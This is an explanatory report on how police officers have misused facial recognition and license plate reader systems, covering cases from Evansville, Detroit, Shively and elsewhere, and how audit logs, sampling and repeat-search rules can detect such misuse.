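# Accountability for Employees Who Misuse AI Tools Inside Institutions

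## What is operator misuse, and what does accountability involve?

Operator misuse is the wrongful or careless use of an AI tool by an employee (the operator) whose employer (the institution) has given them access to it. The institution might be a police department, a hospital or an AI company. Most well-documented cases come from policing, because officers can look up almost anyone's face or car, and lawsuits and public records requests sometimes reveal those lookups. Accountability concerns who must answer for the misuse, to whom, and with what result.

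Two cases from the American Midwest show how much such conduct can vary. Smalley, in *Indiana cop who used Clearview AI facial recognition tech for personal reasons*, reports that an officer in Evansville used a real case number to run facial recognition searches for personal reasons, and resigned when his department noticed. In Detroit, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), an officer requested a search through the proper channels, an examiner cut 73 candidates down to one, and police arrested the wrong woman, Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. The Evansville searches were themselves improper, while the problem in Detroit was what people did with the result of a proper search.

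### How a face search works

A face search begins with a probe image, the photo of the unknown person, often a still from a security camera. A neural network turns the face into a list of numbers, as it has already done for every photo in the database. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that produce 512 numbers per face. The software then compares the lists, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, a · b / (|a| |b|), which is close to 1 for two nearly identical photos and close to 0 for faces with little in common. It sorts the database by this score to produce the candidate list. Police can usually adjust how many candidates come back, and can set a threshold, the minimum score a candidate needs to be returned.

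An examiner then reviews the software's candidates and either rejects them all or gives one to the detective as an investigative lead, meaning a possible identification that needs independent evidence before anyone acts on it. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognize low-resolution faces, describes the examiner as repeating the machine's task on a much smaller set of photos. Detroit adopted new rules when it settled a wrongful arrest suit by Robert Williams. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) reproduces those rules, which also require a second examiner and a supervisor to approve the pick.

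Picking the right face from a list of candidates is difficult. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments. In one, professional examiners scored about 70% when they compared a probe image with the eight closest photos from a passport database. That study used older software, but newer software doesn't obviously help the examiner. A later experiment found that better algorithms make the human task harder because they fill the list with better look-alikes. Longer lists also produce more false alarms and fewer hits. In the Williams case, the examiner had 243 candidates and chose the one the software had ranked ninth.

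And the list gives no sign of whether the right person is in the database at all. A sorted list has a top entry whatever it contains, so, as Bhatta and colleagues point out, every probe image returns a best match. If the database holds no photo of the culprit, the best match is an innocent person who happens to look like the culprit. (Detroit's examiners must now print a warning to this effect on every lead report.)

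A bigger database makes the best wrong match, an innocent person, more convincing. Argueta and colleagues searched for eight men in collections of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 booking photos, each time excluding the man himself. The average cosine similarity score of the best wrong match rose from 0.181 to 0.249 to 0.406. The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, because the sample was small and all eight were Black men from one set of photos. But larger studies of software accuracy show the same trend, and the database in the Williams search held 49 million photos.

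A strict threshold is the obvious remedy, and it works in good conditions. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), British researchers searched a database of about 180,000 photos for people who were in it and people who were not. The software made no errors with the threshold between 3052 and 3981 on the algorithm's own scale. At 2010, it named somebody in 5% of the searches where it should have named nobody. At 7727, it missed 5% of the people it should have found. However, the test photos were in focus, with around 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory cautions that scores shift with image quality, so police may have to adjust the threshold for their own photos.

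Bhatta and colleagues consider the score alone unreliable and suggest checking where the top-ranked person's other photos rank. The right person's other photos should also rank near the top, while a chance look-alike's tend to rank lower. In a preliminary test on mugshot-quality images, when another photo of the top-ranked person ranked second, the right person was in the database about 85% of the time. Detroit's lead reports must include the number and dates of the person's other photos, but not their ranks.

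### License plate readers

License plate readers photograph passing vehicles from the roadside, read the plates with computer vision software, and store each sighting in a database that officers can search. The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance* (2026) explains that the readers don't track cars continuously as GPS does, but the gaps between sightings shrink as more cameras are installed. Flock Safety, one of the largest vendors, has more than 120,000 cameras recording 20 billion scans a month, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). An officer can search the scans without a warrant, using only a login and a plate number, and can also put a car on a "hot list" that sends an alert whenever a camera spots it.

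Plate readers belong beside face search because both use machine vision and both let one person find a stranger. Their misuse is much better documented than that of face search because each search leaves an entry in an audit log, which automatically records who searched for what and when. Enough departments have released their logs that a driver can sometimes look up her own plate online. The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged or accused of misusing plate readers. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists 197 incidents, though the institute, a law firm, is suing cities over the cameras, and its list includes some plain errors.

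Face search has no public record of that kind. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) for one week in August gives total requests and leads and reports zero searches in violation of policy all year, but outsiders can't verify that figure. More plate reader cases are known partly because the records are better, so the difference doesn't show that officers abuse face search less.

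### Three kinds of misuse

Deliberate misuse means using a tool for a purpose the operator knows is not allowed. Tracking an ex-girlfriend is a clear example, but misuse doesn't have to harm anyone. According to the Institute for Justice, when the police department in Moody, Alabama, fired an officer over Flock searches, the chief said there was "no victim in this case" but that the officer had still broken the policy.

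Whether misuse is deliberate depends on the operator's purpose and what he knew about it, and some cases are hard to classify. The Marshall Project reports that San Francisco police investigated an officer who had used Flock to try to find his wife's stolen car. The theft was a real crime, and a colleague with no personal stake could presumably have run the same search. The possible breach was that the officer was working his own family's case. That would be deliberate misuse if he knew the rules forbade it, but not if he thought he was just doing police work. Even if deliberate, it would be far less serious than the stalking cases.

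Unapproved use means trying to do one's job with a tool, or by a route, that the institution has not authorized. Detroit allows face searches only for violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, so a detective who quietly had a shoplifter's photo searched would be an example. A harder case arises in cities that have banned Clearview AI, whose software matches a face against billions of online images. Smalley notes that officers there sometimes ask another police force to run the search. The officer who asks doesn't use the tool, and the one who runs it has permission from his own department. Whether this counts as unapproved use depends on whether the ban covers only the software or also its results. An officer who knows that it covers both is evading it on purpose, even if he only wants to solve a burglary.

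Careless reliance is permitted use in which the operator treats an uncertain output as established fact. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, who accuses a detective in Florence, Kentucky, of arresting him for check fraud based solely on a face recognition match. According to the suit, department policy treated such matches only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank.

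Relying on a face search match goes beyond carelessness when the operator already has evidence against it. Robert Dillon, a Fort Myers man, is suing over his arrest for an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who applied for the warrant knew of a plate reader query indicating that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around that time, and left it out of the application. If that is true, the officer was more than careless, but "deliberate misuse" of the tool doesn't fit either, because looking for a suspect was an allowed purpose. The wrong would be misleading the magistrate, since the face search only supplied a name.

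Employers don't always draw these distinctions. Under Detroit's directive, any violation is major misconduct and the penalty is dismissal, so on paper an officer who pries and one who is careless face the same punishment.

### The parts of accountability

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can give an explanation and receive a judgement of sorts without facing a formal sanction. For example, a sheriff in Jerome County, Idaho searched for his wife's car several times a day and explained that he was checking the system's reliability. The state attorney general considered the matter and brought no charges because he couldn't prove a crime, The Washington Post reports.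 The sheriff resigned months later.

All of this takes place between the actor and the forum, and the person whom police tracked or jailed may get nothing out of it, so repair should be assessed separately. Repair can include paying the victim and looking for other victims. *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that Detroit paid Williams $300,000. In the same settlement, the city agreed to audit arrests and warrants since 2017 that followed a face search, and to notify prosecutors wherever independent evidence was missing. Clearing someone's name can also be hard. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a man who lost his liberty and $45,000, and whose police report remained after a judge ordered the case expunged.

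As for who answers to whom, Bovens observes elsewhere that the actor can be a person or an agency, and so can the forum. In policing the main combinations are these:

| Who answers | For what | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Running the search, or acting on its result | Employer, state certification body, prosecutors, civil courts |
| Supervisor | Approving leads and warrant requests, reviewing searches | Chief or sheriff, oversight board, courts |
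| Institution | Rules, training, access, audits | Courts, city council, lawmakers, oversight board, the public |
| Vendor | Default settings, logs, data sharing | Customers (through contracts), lawmakers, courts |

Accountability breaks down when the person who must answer for misuse runs the body that would judge it. Marci Bakely, a Georgia woman whose ex-boyfriend tracked her with Flock while he was a police chief, asked The Washington Post, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?" Vendors are hard to hold accountable because their contracts rarely penalize them. Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb, got Flock to accept penalties of $22,000 to $70,000 for each unauthorized disclosure, but The Marshall Project notes that the clause does not address misuse by the suburb's own officers.

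### Individuals or institutions

People who would focus on individuals argue first that the operator made a choice. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told The Washington Post that misuse is inevitable because "humans make bad decisions", and that a company can make sure officers know they will answer for it. His company says that misusers are a small share of its 140,000 active users, and he thinks the worst of them would have found another way to do what they did. He also has a commercial interest in the fault lying with his customers' employees. Christian Quinn, a former police commander who now advises agencies and vendors, fears that heavy restrictions would put officers off using plate readers at all. The current sheriff of Jerome County raises the need for deterrence, asking what will stop anyone else if his predecessor gets away with it. Careless officers also often had fair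 warning. If Florence's policy was as Osorio describes it, the detective already knew that a match was only a lead.

Others would focus on institutions, because the misuse is predictable and punishment comes late. Bakely's ex-boyfriend looked up her license plate and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times before he was arrested. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, blames Flock's approach and poor supervision by police leaders. Flock let departments decide whether to turn on settings that might have deterred abuse. Privacy advocates want it to require a case number for every search, though this wouldn't prevent all misuse, since the Evansville officer used the number of a real case. The argument for holding institutions accountable is even stronger for false matches, because nobody intends them and large databases are known to produce look-alikes.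 CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. A lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, involves both individual and institutional responsibility. The officer testified in January 2026 that he took full responsibility for arresting a man named Killinger without corroboration, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, but Killinger's lawyers still allege a systemic failure in the department.

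## How have officers misused search tools?

Courts have convicted few of the officers accused of misusing search tools. Most of the known cases rest on criminal charges, a department's own investigation or an officer's admission. The 2026 plate reader cases are especially unsettled because prosecutors brought many of them between July and October.

### Face searches for private ends

The best-documented case of an officer running personal face searches comes from Evansville, where the police department began using Clearview AI in 2023 with money from the city council. According to American City & County's *Evansville police to add safeguards after officer’s ‘misuse’ of AI software*, the officer had served five years on the force and ran the searches between April and December of that year.

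The department did not discover the misuse until March 2024, when it was renewing its subscription and checked how much each officer used the software to decide how many licenses to buy. Chief Philip Smith described the findings in a statement reproduced in City-County Observer's *EPD Chief Phillip Smith Accepts Officer Resignation for Misconduct* (2024). One officer had run far more searches than his work output could account for. Commanders then found that he had attached a real case number to searches for people who had nothing to do with that case. They also noticed that his images came mainly from social media, whereas investigators usually search with live or security camera images.

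To catch him through the case number alone, a reviewer would have had to open the file and work out what each person in the photos had to do with the case.

When his superiors interviewed him, the officer couldn't explain the searches to Smith's satisfaction. Smith put him on paid leave, then suspended him for 21 days without pay after the investigation confirmed personal use. Smith also recommended that the Police Merit Commission, which had the final say, dismiss him. The officer didn't contest the suspension and resigned before the commission ruled, so the finding of misuse is the department's own.

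Smith told reporters that the officer seemed to have used the tool for "social purposes" and had broken no Indiana law. Two years later, prosecutors elsewhere in Indiana charged officers with felonies over plate reader searches made for personal reasons. The first officer might also have been charged if the tool or the prosecutor had been different.

Smith ordered quarterly audits, but his statement didn't give the number of searches or mention telling the people in the photos. The Clearview contract already required the department to monitor its own use, and Smith said he was pleased with how the department had handled the audit. The audit uncovered the officer's searches, but the department ran it to count licenses because a renewal was due, and by then the last known personal search was about three months old. Without the license count, the searches might well have gone undetected.

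Public cases like this one are still rare for face search. The main one since then involved a detective in New York who was trying to solve a crime.

### Tracking people by license plate

Officers' personal use of license plate readers led to dozens of arrests, dismissals and resignations in 2026. Police in Shively, Kentucky, accuse an officer of running 2,048 searches in Flock, a plate-reader system, on two cars linked to his ex-girlfriend. Z93 Country's *Shively police officer accused of using flock cameras to track woman* (2026) dates the searches to between January 1 and May 2, or about 17 a day. The Louisville station WDRB (2026) reports that he said the searches were for a drug investigation, although there was no criminal case involving her. The Institute for Justice adds that she had an order of protection against him, which evidently did not affect his Flock access.

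An auditing tool that looks for abnormal searches flagged a Kentucky officer accused of misusing Flock cameras, and Flock now requires departments to use the tool, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Kentucky Officer Accused of Misusing Flock Cameras 2,000 Times* (2026). Police arrested him in late August, nearly four months after the last search they list. His department is changing its Flock policy, WDRB reports.

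*Police Investigator Accused of Making Over 4,000 Illegal Flock Camera Searches* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a larger case in Albany County, New York. A senior investigator in the sheriff's office allegedly searched for five people more than 4,000 times over two years, including about 3,000 searches for her ex-girlfriend's car. The sheriff called her "one of my absolute best employees". The Evansville officer's searches stood out because the officer's work didn't justify them, but a busy, well-regarded investigator can hide such searches much more easily. One of the two charges against her is falsifying business records, which suggests that prosecutors object to what she entered as well as to the searches, though Wilkins doesn't report the entries. The sheriff's office has since removed Flock access for staff below supervisor level and ordered an internal affairs audit every 30 days.

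A police lieutenant in Sharonville, a suburb of Cincinnati, searched for someone he knew 29 times in 16 months, few enough that the searches might never have stood out. *An Ohio police lieutenant allegedly used Flock cameras 29 times* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he came forward in June 2026, while the department was auditing its searches, and then admitted them in an interview. A grand jury indicted him in October. The audit also found improper use by others, which the chief said the department had "addressed". It's unclear how serious that misuse was, so the case doesn't show that the lieutenant fared worse for confessing, though other officers weighing a confession might still conclude that he did. Prosecutors have not identified the person he searched for or explained his motive.

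In Indianapolis, prosecutors charged five officers on one day in September 2026, after the police department found possible misuse of license plate readers and referred it to them. The worst allegations concern an 18-year veteran. According to court records quoted in ABC News' *5 Indianapolis police officers charged with misusing license plate readers* (2026), he searched one person's plate more than 170 times in three months and left a note on her car. Another woman told police that he always seemed to arrive at the gym when she was there. The danger of giving someone live location data on a stranger is that they can use it to show up in person, as this officer allegedly did.

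The Institute for Justice summarizes the accusations against the other four. One allegedly tracked his wife and a firefighter he suspected of having an affair with her. Another tracked fellow officers, including one she had dated, and a third tracked her wife's ex-wife. The last allegedly looked up his own ex-wife more than 1,000 times with a colleague's login, so the log would have pointed to the wrong officer. (Gioino gives a figure of more than 950 in six months, presumably for the same man.)

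One case involved very little searching but was possibly among the most dangerous. A San Jose officer used his personal phone to find a car in his department's Flock system and sent its location to his cousin, a domestic violence suspect. The cousin then tracked down his accuser, as Putman reports in *Calif. officer fired for giving ALPR location data to domestic violence suspect* (2026).

The other officer worked in Charlotte, North Carolina. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *CMPD Officer Arrested and Charged with Illegal Access of a Computer* (2026) describes one improper use of Flock and of CJLEADS, a state criminal justice database, on June 16. State investigators discovered it during an unrelated investigation and told the department two days later. According to the Institute for Justice, a drug suspect had asked the officer to look up an undercover investigator's car. WSOC-TV's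 *CMPD officer charged with misusing law enforcement databases* (2026) notes that the department doesn't own the Flock cameras involved and that its officers search cameras in other jurisdictions.

Here is how the six stood when last reported:

| Place | Searches | How they came to light | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shively, Kentucky | 2,048 in four months, on two cars | Flock's auditing tool | On unpaid suspension; faces ten counts, with a pretrial conference due in October 2026 |
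| Albany County, New York | Over 4,000 in two years, on five people | Not reported | On suspension; faces two misdemeanor charges |
| Sharonville, Ohio | 29 in 16 months, on one person | Officer came forward during an audit | On leave; under indictment for one felony |
| Indianapolis, Indiana | From over 170 on one plate to about 1,000 on an ex-wife | Department's own inquiry | Five officers face felony and misdemeanor charges; one has resigned |
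| San Jose, California | Not reported | Not reported | Lost his job; no criminal charge |
| Charlotte, North Carolina | One | State investigators working on something else | On unpaid leave; faces a charge of illegal computer access |

Only in Shively is the officer's stated reason public. None of the criminal cases had reached a verdict.

The Institute for Justice lists larger cases. A grand jury indicted an officer in Lufkin, Texas, on 100 felony counts over more than 10,000 searches that allegedly targeted an ex-girlfriend and her acquaintances, and the department turned off all its Flock cameras. A sheriff's deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces more than 400 felony charges over 6,000 searches.

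Only five of the institute's entries on personal tracking record a plea or a conviction. Officers in Kechi, Kansas, in Costa Mesa, California, and in Westmoreland County, Pennsylvania, pleaded guilty after tracking wives or lovers. An officer in Niceville, Florida, pleaded no contest after an internal audit showed that he had tracked a fellow officer and that officer's spouse. A California jury convicted a Riverside County deputy on several charges in December 2025. After he was arrested for kidnapping his ex-fiancée, he allegedly used Flock to track a friend of hers. It isn't clear how much of the verdict concerned the tracking.

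Employers have punished similar conduct very differently. A lieutenant in Fort Bend County, Texas, was suspended for two days for monitoring several people dozens of times, including one in a "contentious familial relationship" with the lieutenant. An officer in Deer Park, Texas, was suspended for ten days for searching one plate 165 times. Fayetteville, Georgia, fired three officers who had allegedly looked up themselves, friends or relatives. The short entries may omit facts that explain some of these differences, but probably not all of them.

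Officers have also used plate readers against people who criticize or complain about them. Deputies in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, searched for one man's car more than 100 times, allegedly because he had filed a complaint against one of them. In Akron, Ohio, an analyst and an officer tracked an activist known for criticizing the police. They entered "activist recording" as the reason, in breach of department policy. The system ran the search even though, unlike the Evansville officer, they hadn't disguised it.

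### Unapproved use

Dallas police officers ran between 500 and 1,000 searches with Clearview's software, although their department had no contract with the company and had not approved the software for anyone, according to Gizmodo's *Dallas Police Used Face Recognition Software Without Authorization, Installed on Personal Phones*. They had heard about the app from other officers and downloaded it from the company's website. At the time, Clearview did not ask people who signed up for a free trial to prove that they had permission to use it. Company emails also indicated that its chief executive was open to helping officers register with non-work addresses.

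The department learned that its officers were using Clearview when BuzzFeed News called, having obtained data on the app's users from 2018 to February 2020. Department leaders then ordered officers to delete the app from city-issued devices, but let them keep it on their own phones as long as they didn't use it for work. That order addresses unapproved use but not deliberate misuse. An officer who looked up a stranger on his own phone while off duty would not be violating it, and Clearview would hold any record of the search.

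Gizmodo gives no breakdown of whom the officers searched for and mentions no discipline. Some may have been investigating robberies, and others may have been looking up someone they were dating. The Evansville department could tell work searches from personal ones because it had a contract, individual accounts and the searched images. Dallas had none of these to work from. Officers may still use a tool their department never adopted, and that department will know less about their use than one that signed up.

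### Borrowed access

New York police may run face searches only against arrest and parole photos. After a protest at Columbia University, a detective tried to identify a pro-Palestinian demonstrator accused of throwing a rock at a pro-Israeli one. A fire marshal provided a search in Clearview, whose database goes far beyond police photos. Officers identified a 21-year-old student from pictures of him at his high school formal, in a school play and at his graduation, and arrested him. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* describes emails between the detective and the marshal, which a judge quoted at length. The detective thanked the marshal and added, "I'm watching the graduation now," and eleven days later the marshal congratulated the detective on the arrest.

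The judge dismissed the charge two months after the arrest and found that the steps described in the emails clearly broke police policy. This is one of the few cases in which a court, rather than an employer or a prosecutor, has made the finding. It also bears on whether a ban on a tool covers its results, because the judge treated the search as a breach even though the detective apparently never ran Clearview personally. Biometric Update mentions no penalty for either the detective or the marshal.

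Officers and staff also share plate reader access, usually in smaller ways. According to the Institute for Justice, Louisville disciplined a detective for sharing his Flock login with a federal drug agent. In September 2026 it began investigating him again, for allegedly searching for a colleague's car. In Richmond, Virginia, the administrator of the plate reader system gave a federal analyst access, and the analyst ran immigration searches that department policy prohibited. A deputy in Hall County, Georgia, resigned after running ten searches for a co-worker who had no access.

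People who ask an officer to run a search for them sometimes mean well. In Dunwoody, Georgia, an officer looked up a man her colleague was seeing, at the colleague's request, because of worries about the colleague's safety. The department fired the officer who ran the search. If the worry was genuine, either of them could have reported it to a supervisor, so that someone else could decide whether the lookup was justified.

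Some officers also kept access they should have lost. An Akron officer could still search Flock during two absences from duty, one after he shot and killed a 15-year-old boy and the other over sexual assault allegations. The city has since fired him, and he is under criminal investigation. In Oakland County, Michigan, investigators are looking into a former deputy who allegedly logged in after leaving the sheriff's office. Both officers are responsible for what they searched, but it was their employers' job to close their accounts.

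### What the cases share

Almost all of these officers used a working login, their own or a colleague's, and the software worked as designed. Many were breaking a rule their department had already written down. Evansville's guidelines and Clearview's terms both barred personal use, and Shively required officers to give a legitimate reason.

Officers who ran private searches mostly looked up people they knew, especially former partners and those partners' new partners. Colleagues were also common targets. Officers or supervisors in Joliet, Illinois, in Greer, South Carolina, and in Pasadena, Texas, allegedly tracked women or subordinates in their own departments. This kind of misuse is much older than the current technology. Gizmodo cites an Associated Press count of at least 325 incidents between 2013 and 2015 in which officers lost their jobs or faced suspension for abusing police databases,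 and another 250 that ended in milder discipline. A typical records check in those years could give an officer someone's address. A plate reader can show where that person's car was this morning, and the officer can check again later the same day, which is probably why so many recent cases involve hundreds or thousands of searches.

But the high counts may also reflect which officers get caught. A tool that looks for abnormal searches will find an officer who searches 17 times a day far more easily than one who searches once. The Charlotte officer allegedly searched once and was discovered only because state agents were investigating something else, so there could be many officers like him or very few.

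Chance also played a large part in other discoveries. A Milwaukee detective's own Flock searches came to light after he was assigned to investigate another officer's. In Stow, Massachusetts, a woman who said she had changed her identity to escape an officer's abuse learned that he had been searching for her when she used HaveIBeenFlocked, a website where drivers can look up their plates in released logs. In Pinellas County, Florida, a deputy was arrested for running 300 searches on a woman he wanted to date, after reporters at the news outlet TCPalm spotted odd patterns in the sheriff's audit data. Futurism reports that victims, rather than Flock or the police, had uncovered most of the first 14 stalking cases that the Institute for Justice collected. Departments have found a larger share of the recent cases themselves, now that they are looking for them.

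### Why the cases can't give a rate of misuse

The available figures give little idea of what share of officers misuse these tools. The institute now lists 279 incidents, and Flock says it has 140,000 active users, which works out to about one incident per 500 users. But more than 30 of the incidents are misread plates or mistaken alerts, and others concern agencies sharing data improperly. The list also covers several years and several vendors, and some of its dates are wrong. The Sharonville entry, for example, gives December 2026 as the start of searches that began in December 2024.

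The bigger problem is that the list contains only misuse that somebody detected and made public. It held just over 140 incidents when it launched on August 12, 2026, according to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026). Wilkins found 227 a month later. Misconduct can't have risen that fast. Many of the new entries describe searches from months or years before, such as those of an officer in Haines City, Florida, who allegedly looked up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times from September 2024 onward. More misuse came to light in the summer because Flock's auditing tool became mandatory, reporters went through the logs and departments checked their own.

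Jarrett (2026), in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*, reports that 57 of the 170 incidents then in the database came from Georgia, which has roughly 3% of the US population. Georgia officers may be unusually prone to misuse, and Georgia agencies may be unusually willing to audit, dismiss and prosecute, but the data don't distinguish between these explanations. A department that never checks its logs adds no incidents to the database, so a low number for a city is weak evidence that its officers rarely misuse the readers.

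Outsiders mostly have to rely on agencies' own accounts of how their employees use face search, and those accounts can be wrong. When BuzzFeed News contacted the organizations named in its data on Clearview's face search software, more than 1,160 didn't respond. Nearly 280 said their employees had never used the software, but 69 of those later retracted the denial.

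## What do audit logs reveal, and what do they miss?

Plate reader and face search software usually records each search in an audit log, so a department can check what its officers have searched for without relying on their accounts. Many of the searches behind the 2026 plate reader cases were months or years old when someone checked the logs and found them.

### What a log entry contains

Detroit's rules for face searches, part of the Williams settlement in federal court, require each log entry to show the user's name and unit, the date, a case number and a justification. Flock's entries contain more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has published details of a search by an official in Johnson County, Texas, whose stated reason was "had an abortion, search for female". The search covered 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks across nearly the whole country.

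Not every system records all of the fields below.

| Field | What a reviewer can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| User's name and unit | Whose login ran the search, and whether that person's job calls for it | Who was at the keyboard |
| Date and time | Whether the officer was on duty, and whether searches cluster at odd hours | What the officer did next |
| Plate or photo | Who the target was, and how often the same target recurs | Whether the officer knows the target |
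| Case number | Whether the case exists and was open that day | Whether the target has anything to do with it |
| Stated reason | Whether policy allows that purpose | Whether the reason is true |
| Networks and cameras searched | How far the search reached | Whether it needed to reach that far |

Detroit's four required fields don't include the probe photo. The city's rules put it in a separate report, so a reviewer has to open a second document to see whose face the officer was searching for. In Evansville, the photos helped expose the officer's misuse.

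A log also records an officer's search but not what he did with the result. The San Jose officer's entry would show that he looked for a car, but not that he sent its location to his cousin. Detroit tries to address part of this problem by requiring anyone who shares a result in person or by phone to record who received it, when and how, but an officer who leaks a result to a relative is unlikely to record it.

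Logs can also lose old entries. Detroit has to keep its audit trail for at least a year. The Sharonville lieutenant came forward in June 2026 about searches that began in December 2024, so a log that went back only one year would have been missing the first six months of searches. Plate scans are usually deleted sooner. Flock now recommends that departments delete them after seven days instead of 30. That is good for drivers, but a reviewer who opens a month-old search may not be able to see what it returned.

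### Random sampling

The most obvious way to review a log is to read a random sample of it, and it's easy to work out how well this does. Suppose reviewers read a share p of all searches, and a reviewer who reads an improper search recognizes it with probability r. Each improper search then exposes the officer with probability pr. An officer who runs k improper searches escapes only if every one of them slips through, which happens with probability (1 − pr)^k. So the chance of catching him is

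1 − (1 − pr)^k

Take the Sharonville lieutenant and his 29 searches. With a 1% sample and reviewers who never miss anything, the chance is 1 − 0.99^29, or about 25%. But reviewers do miss things, because a single entry with a plausible reason looks like any other. If they recognize one improper search in five, the chance drops to 1 − 0.998^29, or about 6%. (One in five is a guess, for illustration.) Here is the same calculation for some of the other officers:

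| Improper searches | Chance of detection if reviewers never miss | Chance if they recognize one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Charlotte) | 1% | 0.2% |
| 29 (Sharonville) | 25% | 6% |
| 170 (one plate in Indianapolis) | 82% | 29% |
| 2,048 (Shively) | Almost 100% | 98% |

To have a 90% chance of catching the lieutenant, a department would need to review 7.6% of all searches if its reviewers were perfect. With more realistic reviewers, it would need to review 38%, which few departments will do.

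The formula also overstates the chance of detection because it treats each review as a fresh chance to spot the problem. An officer who has found a good excuse will keep using it, and a reviewer who accepts it once will probably accept it again. In an extreme case, there is a 20% chance that the officer's excuse is one a reviewer would see through and an 80% chance that it always works. Then no amount of sampling raises the chance of detection above 20%, and the Shively figure falls from 98% to 20%. Sampling officers instead of searches would help, because a reviewer who reads one officer's whole history can notice that the same car keeps coming up, whatever the excuse.

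Random sampling can estimate how much misuse there is, which no targeted method can do. Suppose a department ran about 115,000 searches, and reviewers properly checked a random 1% of them and found nothing wrong. By a standard rule of thumb, zero cases in n trials means that the true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), so the whole log could still contain up to about 300 improper searches. A clean 1% sample therefore isn't very reassuring, but it does give an upper estimate of the misuse.

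### Unusual volume and repeated targets

Counting searches per officer takes little effort and requires no judgement about individual entries. It worked in Evansville because commanders compared the officer's searches with his work output. A raw count might only have picked out the busiest detective. Counting wouldn't catch the Sharonville lieutenant, who averaged fewer than two improper searches a month.

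Checking for repeated searches of the same person or plate catches this kind of misuse much more reliably than random sampling. A rule that flags any officer who searches for one person five times within 90 days would have flagged the lieutenant. His 29 searches spanned 488 days, which six 90-day periods can cover, so at least one period must contain five or more searches. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% or a 25% chance of catching him. If someone had run the rule regularly, it would have flagged him within the 16 months.

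The threshold matters, though. He averaged about five searches every 90 days, so a rule that flagged ten in that period would have caught him only if he had bunched them together. A low threshold will flag many honest detectives who check every morning for a fugitive's car. This is tolerable as long as a flag leads to a question and not a suspension, because a detective with a real fugitive can point to the file.

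A rule that flags repeated searches will not catch an officer who searches once, as in Charlotte. An officer can also avoid repeating a plate, because Flock users can search without a full plate number. Somebody who knows that his ex-wife drives a red pickup with a dented door might find it by description. The rule should count searches per target across the whole department, not only per login, because an officer who alternated between several accounts might otherwise never reach the threshold on any of them.

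Flock released its own version, Audit Assistance, in April 2026. According to The Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), it looks for patterns such as repeated searches of one plate and bursts of searches in the middle of the night. Kantra (2026) adds that it can flag an officer who searches the same plate under several different case numbers. This is a clever test because an officer making up reasons has to either reuse one case number, and risk someone asking why that case needs so many searches, or change numbers and leave an inconsistency.

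The company won't disclose its exact criteria because it says officers would use them to avoid detection. That is a fair point, since an officer who knew the limit was five could stop at four. But outsiders also can't tell how high the limit is. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project at New York University's law school recommends "a healthy dose of skepticism" until there is evidence that the tool works, and says it shouldn't replace human audits.

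The ACLU, a civil liberties group, points out that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so nobody can say whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%. It wants an independent evaluator to test the tool. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told reporters that "Flock actually found cops that abused their power". Both can be right, since a tool that finds dozens of officers may still miss hundreds. At modest cost, an evaluator could plant fake improper searches in the log and count how many the tool flags, or have people read the full histories of randomly chosen officers and check whether the tool had already found the misusers they identify.

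### Checking the reason against the case file

The most thorough method is to check whether the reason an officer gave is true. A reviewer would ask whether the case exists, whether it was open on the day of the search, whether the officer had any role in it, and whether the target appears in the file. Software connected to the department's records could answer most of the first three questions. Checking the file for the target, which would have exposed the Evansville officer, often requires a person.

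Until recently, many log entries gave reviewers nothing to check. Flock did not let departments require a case number until July 2025. The Washington Post reviewed records of misuse cases and found that some officers frequently looked up cars without giving any details that tied the search to an investigation. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026) describes logs that EFF obtained through a public records request. In entries dating from roughly 2023 into 2026, officers had filled in the mandatory reason field with "LMAO", "idk" or random keystrokes. In late 2025 Flock began steering officers toward a drop-down menu, and many of them picked "other".

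A joke in the reason field doesn't prove that the search was improper. An officer working a real burglary might type "idk" because he is tired and the system accepts it. But such an entry is useless to a reviewer, who can't tell the tired officer from a stalker. The officers must also have expected that nobody would read what they typed, which is worrying in itself.

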